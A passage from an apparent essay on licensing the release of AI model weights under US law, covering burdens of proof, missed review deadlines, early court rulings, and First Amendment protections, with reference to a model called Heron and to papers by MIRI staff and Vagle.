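The last repair conflicts with several proposals discussed earlier, which would make the developer prove that its model is safe. As a compromise, the law could require the developer to run the tests and submit the results before the authority considers its application. If the authority then rejected the application, it would have to convince a judge that Heron is dangerous. This would be easy, since the company's own testers found the skill in April. It would be harder with a borderline model, and some dangerous models would probably be approved.

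The law also has to settle what happens when the authority misses a deadline. If the licence is then automatic, an overworked office could let a dangerous model out permanently by failing to review it in time. If a missed deadline counts as a refusal, the deadline doesn't protect the applicant. For open release, the law could require the authority to go to court before the sixty days ran out, and let the company supply Heron through guarded hosted access in the meantime.

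The final ruling in a lawsuit over an access ban may come too late to matter. New Jersey's law was more than seven years old when an appeals court ruled on the speech claim, while open-weight models trail the best models at hacking by months. If a judge suspends the ban at the start of the lawsuit, the company can publish Heron immediately, and winning later will not help the government. If the judge leaves the ban in place for years, the company may win the right to publish a model nobody wants any more. The first hearing therefore largely settles the matter, so a legislature should write down its evidence of danger before anyone sues.

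Mark did most of the work on the paper. MIRI, where Scher works, introduces a retitled version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), as a starting point on a subject outside its expertise. MIRI also wants much stricter controls on AI than this, so it has an interest in finding them lawful. But *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) reaches a similar practical conclusion. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

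That seems right even if the courts eventually decide that weights are not speech. The June order against Anthropic shows what can happen when licensing lacks such protections. Anthropic could not tell whether the government was punishing it for its model or its politics. A published test and access to a judge within days would have given it a way to find out.
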